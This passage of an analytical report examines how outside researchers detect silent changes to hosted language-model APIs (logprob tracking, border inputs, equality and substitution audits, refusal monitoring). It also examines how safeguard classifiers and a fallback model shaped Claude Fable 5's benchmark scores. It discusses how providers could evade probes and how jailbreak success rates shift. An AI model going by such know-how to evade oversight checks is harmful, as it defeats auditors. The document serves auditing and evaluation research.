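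OpenAI's record of no detected changes is some evidence of stability, but 6.9 years of observation is not much. If changes occurred at random at a steady rate of 0.43 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. Chauvin and colleagues monitored one of the OpenAI endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025 and detected no change. The following spring, requests to the same name returned 129 fingerprints. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that most fingerprint changes have little or no effect on the output.

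No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

The method can miss changes to safeguards, which is a more serious gap for research on defences. Chauvin and colleagues used the single letter "x" as their prompt, which no safeguard classifier has any reason to block, so a provider could have replaced every filter on its service without affecting the probabilities they recorded. They could also include only endpoints that return token probabilities, which were 23% of those they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google. The low rate for closed models is therefore evidence about the models at three companies, not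 about their safeguards or the industry.

### Eighteen months of one chemistry test

A shift in token probabilities may be too small to affect a test score. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) measured scores directly in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked four GPT models to predict the band gap of chemical compounds (the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current) and repeated the test with the same prompts and compounds over 18 months, up to December 2025.

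Let $E_t$ be a model's typical error at time $t$ and $\bar{E}$ its average over the whole period. The published measure of variation is the largest relative distance from the average:

$$V=\max_t \frac{|E_t-\bar{E}|}{\bar{E}}$$

$V$ was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a GPT model that the team had trained further on such problems, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. Because $V$ records only the worst moment, it tends to rise as researchers add measurements, even if the provider changes nothing. The study followed only GPT models. An open model stored on the team's own machines and tested on the same days would have shown how much of the 9% to 19% was ordinary randomness.

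The figure for GPT-4o is too large to dismiss in this way. Venugopal and colleagues trace it to a change at OpenAI's endpoint on 20 November 2024, when the error shifted within a day. The date matches the one in the snapshot name gpt-4o-2024-11-20, so an alias may have moved to that version. But in 2026 the fingerprints for "gpt-4o" matched the August snapshot, not the November one. Either OpenAI moved the alias back, or the team's requests went through another name, or something else changed that day. Whatever the cause, GPT-4o's error measured before that date would have been a poor guide to its error just afterwards.

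### Endpoints that disappeared

Sarkar set out to test whether LLMs describe the structure of a prompt the same way each time. He tested eight open models on one commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When he tried them again on 17 August, the host had retired four of them, all on 15 July. Of the fifteen models he names in the study, including some he had tried without success, ten were gone.

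These models had open weights, so another researcher could still run a published copy, though not in the configuration the host had used. With a closed model the loss would have been complete, because outside researchers would have no copy of the weights.

The withdrawals also stopped Sarkar from finding the cause of a mistake. In an early version of his study, he called the models of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, structurally inaccessible because his requests to them kept failing. He later noticed that his own software stopped waiting for a response after 60 seconds, which may be too short for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. By then the host had retired those models, so he withdrew the claim without establishing what had gone wrong. He could recheck most of his other results only because he had stored 293 raw outputs instead of just the scores.

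Losing four of eight models in ten weeks is a high rate, but it comes from one host in one summer. It shouldn't be applied to the large developers, which usually announce retirements in advance, though their models disappear too. In a review that Sarkar cites, model retirement was the only obstacle to reproducing studies with commercial LLMs that was specific to those models.

### When the judges change

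People complain that nearly every popular chatbot has "got dumber", and these complaints are often treated as evidence that the model was secretly changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested another explanation, that the people judging the answers had become stricter. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad".

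The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of dated snapshots or models with fixed open weights. A voter sees answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and has a threshold $r$ for an acceptable answer. The voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_a,q_b)<r$$

If such votes become more common while the models stay the same, then $r$ has risen, voters are noticing more faults, or something else about the task has changed, such as the difficulty of the prompts.

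For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. Fourteen pairs appeared often in both years, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase remained when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared within the votes of the same person, at 1.90 points a month, though the study identifies people by network address, which several people may share. People had become harder to please, but in 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner.

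Nobody outside the companies can verify that a dated snapshot stayed the same, so using snapshots as a fixed standard assumes part of what is in dispute. But the increase also appeared for pairs of open-weight models, and a secret decline is unlikely to have affected 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models at once. Rising standards are a convincing explanation for this period, and a good reason to distrust complaints as evidence of change. They don't cast doubt on the measured cases, because stricter voters can't alter token probabilities or errors in predicted band gaps.

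People who judge whether attacks succeed may also change their standards as they see more capable models, because deciding whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a success is an absolute verdict, like "both are bad". Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift on Chatbot Arena by estimating it from votes on other fixed models in the same month, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

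### How often a change alters a finding

None of these studies measured how often a provider's changes overturn a published attack success rate. That would take the same attacks, run at intervals on the same named system and scored by the same judge. The live monitoring gives a rough idea of how often the underlying model shifts. If changes occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is

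$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

At the rates calculated above, a second team that repeats a test after six months has about a 12% chance of encountering a detectable shift in the output distribution at the three closed providers, and about a 42% chance at the hosts of open models. Many such shifts would barely change a test score. The 12% figure is based on three events.

A successful replication supports the view that closed models are often stable enough for results to be reproduced. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2025 study in which LLMs tried to fix faulty Python programs using different kinds of feedback. GPT-4o repaired 55.6% of the programs on average, compared with 56.4% in the original study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60.2%, compared with 60.8%. Feedback from failed tests helped most in both studies.

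The smaller comparisons held up less well. On one of the two sets of problems, GPT-4o's success with test feedback fell from 85.6% in the original to 78.7% in the replication, or about 11 problems out of 164, and a plain request to fix the code did slightly better. Removing the repair guidelines from the prompt gave the worst score of seven variants in the original, but beat the standard prompt in the replication. Lalonde and colleagues regard such differences as normal variation for LLMs, which is plausible, but their data can't rule out a change by the provider. Anthropic deprecated the Claude snapshot during their study, so a later replication might not have been possible.

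Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) had the same difficulty with GPT-5.5 in *MC-CXR*, which tested whether misleading notes could make a model abandon a correct reading of a chest X-ray. When they reran the standard test on 73 images through the same alias, 5 answers changed for one type of note and 8 for another, even at a temperature of zero. The API didn't return a snapshot identifier, so they couldn't tell drift from randomness. They also tested an instruction to trust the image over the notes, which reduced the rate of wrong switches by 18 percentage points for the first type and 36 for the second. If all the changed answers had gone in the same direction, they would have accounted for only 7 and 11 points. Whatever caused the changes, they were too few to explain the instruction's benefit.

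For tests of ordinary skills on a dated snapshot, changes big enough to reverse a large effect within a few months seem uncommon. A difference of two or three points between methods may not survive a rerun, even if the provider changes nothing. Results obtained through an alias or a chat product are riskier, as the GPT-4o shift of November 2024 shows. Attack success rates are probably the least stable. In the one direct comparison, the success rate of the AIM jailbreak on GPT-4 changed by 47 points in three months. Providers also have a reason to change the behaviour these tests measure, and they can do so with a filter that neither a fingerprint nor a one-letter prompt would reveal.

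## Whether an outsider can detect a change

Someone who suspects that a hosted system has changed can send it the same prompts as before and compare the answers. Since a single different answer proves nothing, the tester has to compare two collections of answers and decide whether they differ by more than chance, which statisticians call a two-sample test. If $P$ is the distribution of answers at the earlier date and $Q$ is the distribution now, the choice is between

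$$H_0: P=Q \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: P\neq Q$$

A *false alarm* is a report of a change when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and a *missed change* is a failure to report a real difference. The *power* of a test is the share of real changes that it detects. Moving the threshold for an alarm reduces one error and increases the other. Collecting more answers can reduce both, but it costs money, and whether anyone keeps a monitor running depends on the cost. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which put benchmark questions to five hosted models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

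Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a system never changes, an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises about 438 alarms a year. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore ignored any difference less than 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare complete answers, so their method works on any service that returns text. They use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It rests on a similarity score $k$ for two answers to the same prompt:

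$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(w,w')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,w)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from $P$, $w$ and $w'$ are two answers from $Q$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If nothing has changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble other old ones, so the result is zero.

Suppose a model answers a prompt "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and after an update it gives each answer half the time. Let $k$ be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two old answers match with probability 0.68, two new answers with probability 0.50, and an old and a new answer with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.18.

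Exact matches between longer answers are too rare to be useful, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They tested this on five open models, which they altered by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation) or adding a hidden statistical mark to the output (watermarking). The models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia. With ten answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

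The test could also detect fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time, even from the model's answers to the Wikipedia prompts. This suggests that training on one subject slightly changes a model's answers on others.

The test can compare a service's answers with its own earlier ones, or with those of an open model that the tester runs. Gao and colleagues made the second comparison in summer 2024 for 31 endpoints offering Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and one Perplexity endpoint differed about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and that the company did not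 see the results before publication.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. On smaller models with quantised weights, the same test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about what raising alarms at random 5% of the time would achieve. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model, and warns that differences in serving software can produce false results. This is a risk when comparing an API with a local copy, but not when comparing an API's outputs with its own earlier ones, unless the provider changes its software.

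The test in *Model Equality Testing* can be adapted to other outputs. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, applies the MMD to agents' tool choices, counting two choices as similar only if both the task type and the selected option match.

### Comparing token probabilities

Logprobs give a tester more information per request than the generated token alone, because they show how probable the leading options were as well as which one the model drew. In a method called logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the prompt "x", request one token of output, and record the logprobs of the most probable tokens. APIs return only the top 5 to 20, so when a token is missing from a reply, the researchers assign it the lowest logprob in that reply.

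For each token $i$, they average the earlier values to get $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and the later values to get $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all $n$ tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The following invented example has two tokens and four requests at each date.

| Token | Earlier logprobs | Average | Later logprobs | Average |
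| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.61, −0.61 | −0.60 |
| "The" | −1.20, −1.17, −1.22, −1.21 | −1.20 | −1.02, −1.00, −0.99, −0.99 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so $S$ is 0.15. A permutation test shows whether this is more than noise. The tester pools all eight requests and calculates $S$ for each of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four. If the date made no difference, the real division should give a value of $S$ similar to the others. Only the real division and the same division with its groups swapped give a value as high as 0.15. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this large if nothing changed, is 2/70, or about 3%. With more requests, there are too many divisions to try them all, so the software takes a random sample.

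### How small a change the methods can find

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to compare methods on changes of known size. It consists of 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions were fine-tuned on 1 to 512 real conversations, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which needs less compute and adds a small set of trained numbers to the existing weights. Others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added. They applied these changes to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

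They compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a simple benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen changed model gets a higher test score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
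| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall scores are weak evidence that logprob tracking is more accurate. But it is far cheaper and detected much smaller changes. Its AUC was above 0.9 even when only about a thousandth of the weights were missing. The algebra questions reached that level only when about a sixteenth were missing, and Model Equality Testing only when about half were.

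At these costs, a monitor collects one answer per prompt per hour. Each test in the comparison used ten answers per prompt from each version, so collecting the new version's answers would take ten hours. An AUC also depends on the mix of changes in the benchmark. TinyChange includes many deliberately tiny changes, which helps explain why Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its original trial.

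LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. In one model, a single step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a single step of LoRA. A small safety update made with LoRA could therefore go unnoticed more easily.

Logprob tracking works only if the API returns logprobs, and only 23% of working OpenRouter endpoints did. Access can also disappear. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests to the GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 output tokens, though its own API still accepted them.

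### Inputs on which two tokens are nearly tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that detects changes without logprobs. It looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. A tiny change in the model can alter the first token of the answer to such a prompt, so B3IT reads only that token.

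Low temperature makes this possible. With two tokens whose logits differ by $\Delta$, the softmax formula gives the leading one a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Suppose an update increases $\Delta$ by 0.01. The table shows how much $p$ changes.

| Gap before and after | At $T=1$ | At $T=0.001$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 → 0.01 | 50.0% → 50.2% | 50% → 99.995% |
| 1 → 1.01 | 73.1% → 73.3% | 100% → 100% |

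At an ordinary temperature, a tester would need a huge number of answers to notice either change. At a very low temperature, a prompt with two equally likely answers starts giving the same one almost every time after the update. A prompt with a clear favourite gives that answer both before and after, so it doesn't help the tester detect the update.

The B3IT study proves this in general by calculating a ratio of signal to noise. For two tokens, its formula reduces to

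$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,g^2$$

where $g$ is the rate at which the gap moves as the weights change. For tied tokens, $p(1-p)$ stays at ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ falls. Otherwise $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the ratio goes to zero.

Exact ties are common in practice, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to rounding and to random differences between requests. They would almost never occur if computers had unlimited precision. To find ties, B3IT sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts and later compares these answers with three new ones per prompt.

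Three new answers to one prompt are too few for a firm conclusion, because even if a perfect tie persists, all three will be the same a quarter of the time by chance. B3IT therefore averages over the five prompts, and the live trial counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Logprob tracking still did slightly better than B3IT.

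Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints. The share rose to 78% when they let some models write a little reasoning before answering. The method could not work on two endpoints because the models wrote out their reasoning first and the API hid it.

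The monitoring covered 53 endpoints from an earlier selection, checked daily for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. The changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes, in which Together redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. This shows that the method can catch a real replacement. But all 131 endpoints had an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, and GPT-4.1, at $3 for input and $12 for output, was far above that limit. The trial therefore provides little evidence about border inputs in the leading closed models.

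### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

A provider might also answer only some requests with a cheaper model and charge for the one the customer chose. This is harder to detect because most answers still come from the chosen model. Honest providers may also return unusual answers because they use a different temperature, discourage repeated words or add a short system prompt. A test that accepts only one set-up will wrongly flag these providers.

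Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate these cases. They assume that an honest setting shifts all the answers in a batch, whereas substitution adds a few answers that the claimed model would hardly ever write. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising it finds each answer:

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

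The surprisal $s_t$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token at position $t$. Its expected value is $H_t$ and its variance is $\sigma_t^2$. A score near zero is typical, and a high score means the answer contains tokens that are unlikely under the model.

The auditor next finds the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero, which removes most of the shift from honest settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest hosts with 16 to 19 configurations per test condition. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of honest audits would not exceed, and they took the highest of these as the limit. In one test condition, the limit was 7 unusual answers out of 200.

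They tested the method on real answers from hosts of two open models, mixed with answers from other models. The table shows the results for 200 requests when a closely related model supplied 10% of the answers.

| Claimed model | Answers | Audits that caught the substitution | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | 69% | 0.2% |
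| Gemma-4-31B-it | Short | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Long | 100% | 6.9% |

Across all the substitutes, the method detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 conditions. It did worst on the previous release of Qwen, served on the developer's own platform. With long answers, it almost never detected this older model when the model wrote 10% of them, and detected it at most 7% of the time when the share was 25%. This is a significant weakness because an older release is an obvious substitute for a provider to use.

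The audits cost less than $0.16 each in API charges. Under the same limits, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and a second test caught none of the substitutions on short answers. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the second test usually generates 100 answers from a local copy of the model and checks where the API's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. Mei and colleagues, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, designed both their own method and the comparison, so an independent trial would be valuable.

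The audit can allow for honest settings only if the auditor knows what they are. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their simulations, the audit wrongly flagged Qwen's own developer 27% of the time on short answers. One host openly added its own system prompt, and even with the full list of settings, the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones.

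API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models. Logprob tracking and B3IT can, because they need only earlier answers from the same service. However, they show only whether something has changed since monitoring began, not whether the service was running the advertised model at that point.

### The cause and size of a change

An alarm from any of these tests does not show what caused the change, because new weights, a different system prompt and a new type of GPU can all change the same probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues intend logprob tracking as a cheap first check that prompts a more thorough investigation, and argue that providers should disclose any systematic change in output, whatever its cause.

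The practical size of the change is also unclear. Logprob tracking can detect one step of fine-tuning, which may have no effect that a user would see. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD with differences in accuracy on a set of programming problems and found a moderate correlation ($R^2=0.39$). The MMD therefore gives some indication of practical importance, but it can't replace a new test of the behaviour in question.

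Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, start from the behaviour instead. The tester chooses a way to score answers between 0 and 1, such as a measure of toxicity, and a tolerance $\epsilon$ for changes too small to matter. The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the old and new scores differ. After each batch of $b$ prompts, the wealth becomes

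$$W_t=W_{t-1}\prod_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1+\phi(B_i)-\phi(B'_i)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

$B_i$ and $B'_i$ are the old and new systems' scores for the same prompt, and $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on the earlier batches to tell them apart. If the behaviour has changed by no more than the tolerance, the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, so the tester can check after every batch and raise an alarm at 20 without the overall risk of a false alarm exceeding 5%.

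Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three open models, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test with zero tolerance detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and larger changes took fewer samples to detect. False alarms stayed below 5%. Someone studying a defence could replace the toxicity score with a judge's verdict on each attack. The tolerance would then be proportional to a difference in attack success rates, which is much easier to interpret than a distance between token probabilities. An outsider who no longer had access to the old system would have to use stored answers to the same prompts, and could not extend the comparison once those ran out.

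Behavioural fingerprinting identifies which known model is behind a service from the way it answers selected questions. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, which distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy using eight questions. Its designers chose questions whose answers stay the same after small changes, which helps it recognise a model under different system prompts, so a match doesn't show that the model is unchanged. Ristea and Mavroudis propose a fingerprint for detecting drift in a model whose name stays the same, but expect constant variation in OpenAI's servers to make it hard to build.

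### Probes that a provider can recognise

All these tests assume that the provider treats the tester like any other user. A provider that recognised the test prompts could send them to the old system or return stored answers from it. It could also adjust a new model until it gave the expected answers. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no test relying on those prompts could then expose the change.

A provider could easily recognise a single "x" sent every hour, especially if the method is public, and treat it differently. Chauvin and colleagues reply that special treatment could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Border inputs may be safer because they mostly differ between models, so providers have no standard list to prepare for. But the provider can see every request, and an account that repeats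 the same meaningless tokens stands out.

A tester can make it harder for a provider to evade detection by using several accounts, mixing probes with ordinary requests, and holding back some prompts until other tests suggest a change. Even with these precautions, matching answers would not prove that the system is the same. If the provider does not cooperate, an outsider's best evidence is a detected difference. Hardware attestation, where available, gives stronger evidence than matching answers that two configurations are the same.

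### The blind spot for safeguards

A provider need not hide anything for a harmless probe to miss a change in its safeguards. Suppose an input classifier blocks request $x$ with probability $b(x)$. The distribution of replies $y$ is then

$$Q(y\mid x)=\big(1-b(x)\big)\,M(y\mid x)+b(x)\,R(y\mid x)$$

where $M$ is the distribution of the model's own answers and $R$ is the distribution of replies to blocked requests, either refusals or answers from a fallback. If the provider changes the classifier so that it blocks more questions about explosives, $b$ rises for those questions but stays at zero for the letter "x". No statistical method can then find a difference in the replies to "x", however many the tester collects. An output classifier leads to the same conclusion, provided that it never blocks the harmless answers to the probe.

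This is an inference from how such systems work, because none of the studies of these four methods tested whether a harmless probe can detect a change to a separate classifier. TinyChange contains only changes to the weights. The table applies the same reasoning to other changes a provider might make, with experimental support where it exists.

| Change | Would a harmless one-token probe notice? | Basis |
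| --- | --- | --- |
| Additional safety training of the model | Usually, though perhaps not with LoRA | Fine-tuning experiments with logprob tracking and B3IT |
| New system prompt for all users | Probably | Reasoning; API-TAIL usually flagged a host that added one, but used ordinary prompts |
| New threshold for a separate classifier | No | Reasoning |
| Different fallback model | No | Reasoning |
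| New detector that only reads the model's internal activity | No | Reasoning |
| Stricter rules for certain accounts | Only if the tester's account is affected and the rules apply to the probe | Reasoning |

A provider may install a new classifier together with new weights or serving software. A probe might then raise an alarm because of the weights or software rather than the classifier. The lack of an alarm would still be no evidence that the classifier is the same.

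*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. About every two weeks, the study's system, AI Watchman, prompted OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social and political topics, and recorded refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's image in the world, rose from 20% to 60%. Refusal rates on related topics remained fairly stable, and GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two articles about abortion, and OpenAI had announced neither this change nor the one in GPT-4.1.

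Chauvin and colleagues were recording GPT-4.1's response to "x" in August 2025 and flagged no change at any OpenAI endpoint that year. This is the expected result if OpenAI changed a safeguard for particular topics. But it is weak evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it changed anything, and the two studies may have reached different servers. Each topic also had at most ten articles, so the rise from 20% to 60% involved only about four articles.

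AI Watchman normally sent each prompt once per round, so a different result could easily be due to chance. Over the whole study, GPT-4.1 sometimes answered and sometimes refused the same article in 173 cases, or 5.55% of the total. To check an apparent increase in refusals about abortion, Dai and colleagues reran a few prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, and the unrelated "Skilled worker" never. It had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the earlier rounds, but at a constant refusal rate of 75%, a single request would still get an answer one time in four. They conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but they could not tell whether a policy had changed.

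AI Watchman shows that monitoring safeguards requires sending requests that the safeguards might act on, and repeating each one enough times to estimate how often the system refuses it. Requests near the refusal threshold are the most useful because, as with border inputs, a small change can reverse the outcome. They are also slower and riskier to use than a single letter. Each round of AI Watchman took about ten days, and a tester who regularly sends prompts that come close to breaking a ban on weapons information may lose their account.

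Some providers make certain changes easier to detect. OpenAI offers a moderation classifier as a separate service, so Dai and colleagues could monitor it directly. They cite earlier research saying that ChatGPT uses this classifier too, but an outsider can't confirm that the public version has the same settings as the one in ChatGPT. If an API reports which classifier blocked each request, a tester can track how often each classifier blocks requests, but only for the requests in the test.

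## Whether a score belongs to the model or to its safeguards

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, was one of the systems whose API reported classifier blocks, so evaluators could see when the model had not answered a question itself. They made different decisions about whether to count answers from its substitute, Claude Opus 4.8, towards Fable 5's score. Deciding which part of a system to credit was therefore a problem for ordinary leaderboards as well as for research on defences.

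### How Fable 5 handled flagged requests

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, describes classifiers for offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Another safeguard covered frontier LLM development. Anthropic tuned the classifiers mainly to be hard to get past and accepted that they would block some harmless technical work. At launch, it intended Opus 4.8 to take over on every topic related to biology or cybersecurity.

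In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding agent Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over blocked requests automatically. The API refused them unless the developer had asked for a fallback in that call, because there was no setting for a whole account. If an agent handed work to helper agents, their calls needed the setting too. Even with the fallback on, the API returned a refusal if Opus 4.8 was overloaded or the tester had reached its rate limit, so a score could depend on how busy the servers were.

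Testers also had to check carefully which model had answered. When a classifier interrupted an answer partway through, the API kept Fable 5's text and Opus 4.8 continued from there, with a marker at the switch. Later turns could go straight to Opus 4.8 without any marker. Bricken and colleagues therefore tell developers to check the usage record, which lists the models used on each turn. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. A tester who read only the answers would have credited them all to Fable 5.

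### What the evaluators did

Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares commercial models, tested Fable 5 before its release with the fallback on and counted every answer, including those from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had the highest score, 64.9, on the organisation's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions, and Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8's own score.

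Blending the two models' answers can make the better model's lead look smaller. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions for both scores. If it did as well as a substitute as it did alone, Fable 5's whole lead came from the other 91% of questions, and a lead of 7 points overall means a lead of about 7.7 points on those.

Vals AI, another evaluation company, also used the fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) ranked the model first on its main index. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. The main index score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

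*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of professional projects, many of which took experts days or weeks. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, where the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic and could happen in the middle of a project. The switch affected about 35% of the tasks. The evaluators published separate results for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and the tasks Opus 4.8 worked on, along with a combined score.

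The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, published no verified score for Fable 5. It requires every provider it tests to agree not to keep the foundation's unpublished tasks, but Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. This rule was enough to prevent the test, regardless of what the classifiers would have done. Anthropic describes the later Claude Opus 5 as compatible with zero data retention.

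### What the second model contributed

Let $f$ be the share of tasks that the classifiers divert, $a$ the first model's success rate on the tasks it keeps, and $b$ the success rate on the diverted tasks. The blended score is

$$B=(1-f)\,a+f\,b$$

If refusals count as failures, $b$ is zero and only $(1-f)a$ remains. The difference between Vals AI's two GPQA scores is $fb$, so Opus 4.8 supplied about 37.6 of the 93.18 points.

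The two scores also put limits on $f$. The classifiers must have diverted at least 37.6% of the questions, because $b$ can't exceed 100%, and at most 44.4%, because $a$ can't either. The lower limit implies that Fable 5 correctly answered at least 89% of the questions that weren't diverted. The lower score mainly reflects how often the classifiers diverted questions, though it is the right figure for a customer who uses the API without a fallback. Neither score shows how well Fable 5 would have done on the diverted questions.

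A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. Then $f=1$ and $B=b$, so any score under Fable 5's name would have been Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without Fable's classifiers. Anthropic's own results, as given in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, were 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. Users of Fable 5 could not benefit from that difference.

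### A one-point gap in Agents' Last Exam

The published figures for Agents' Last Exam do not fit the formula. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. With $f=0.35$, the blend should be

$$0.65\times22.8\%+0.35\times17.6\%\approx21.0\%$$

but the reported combined score was 22.0%. Rounding can't account for the difference. To get 22.0% from these two rates, the diverted share would have to be about 15%.

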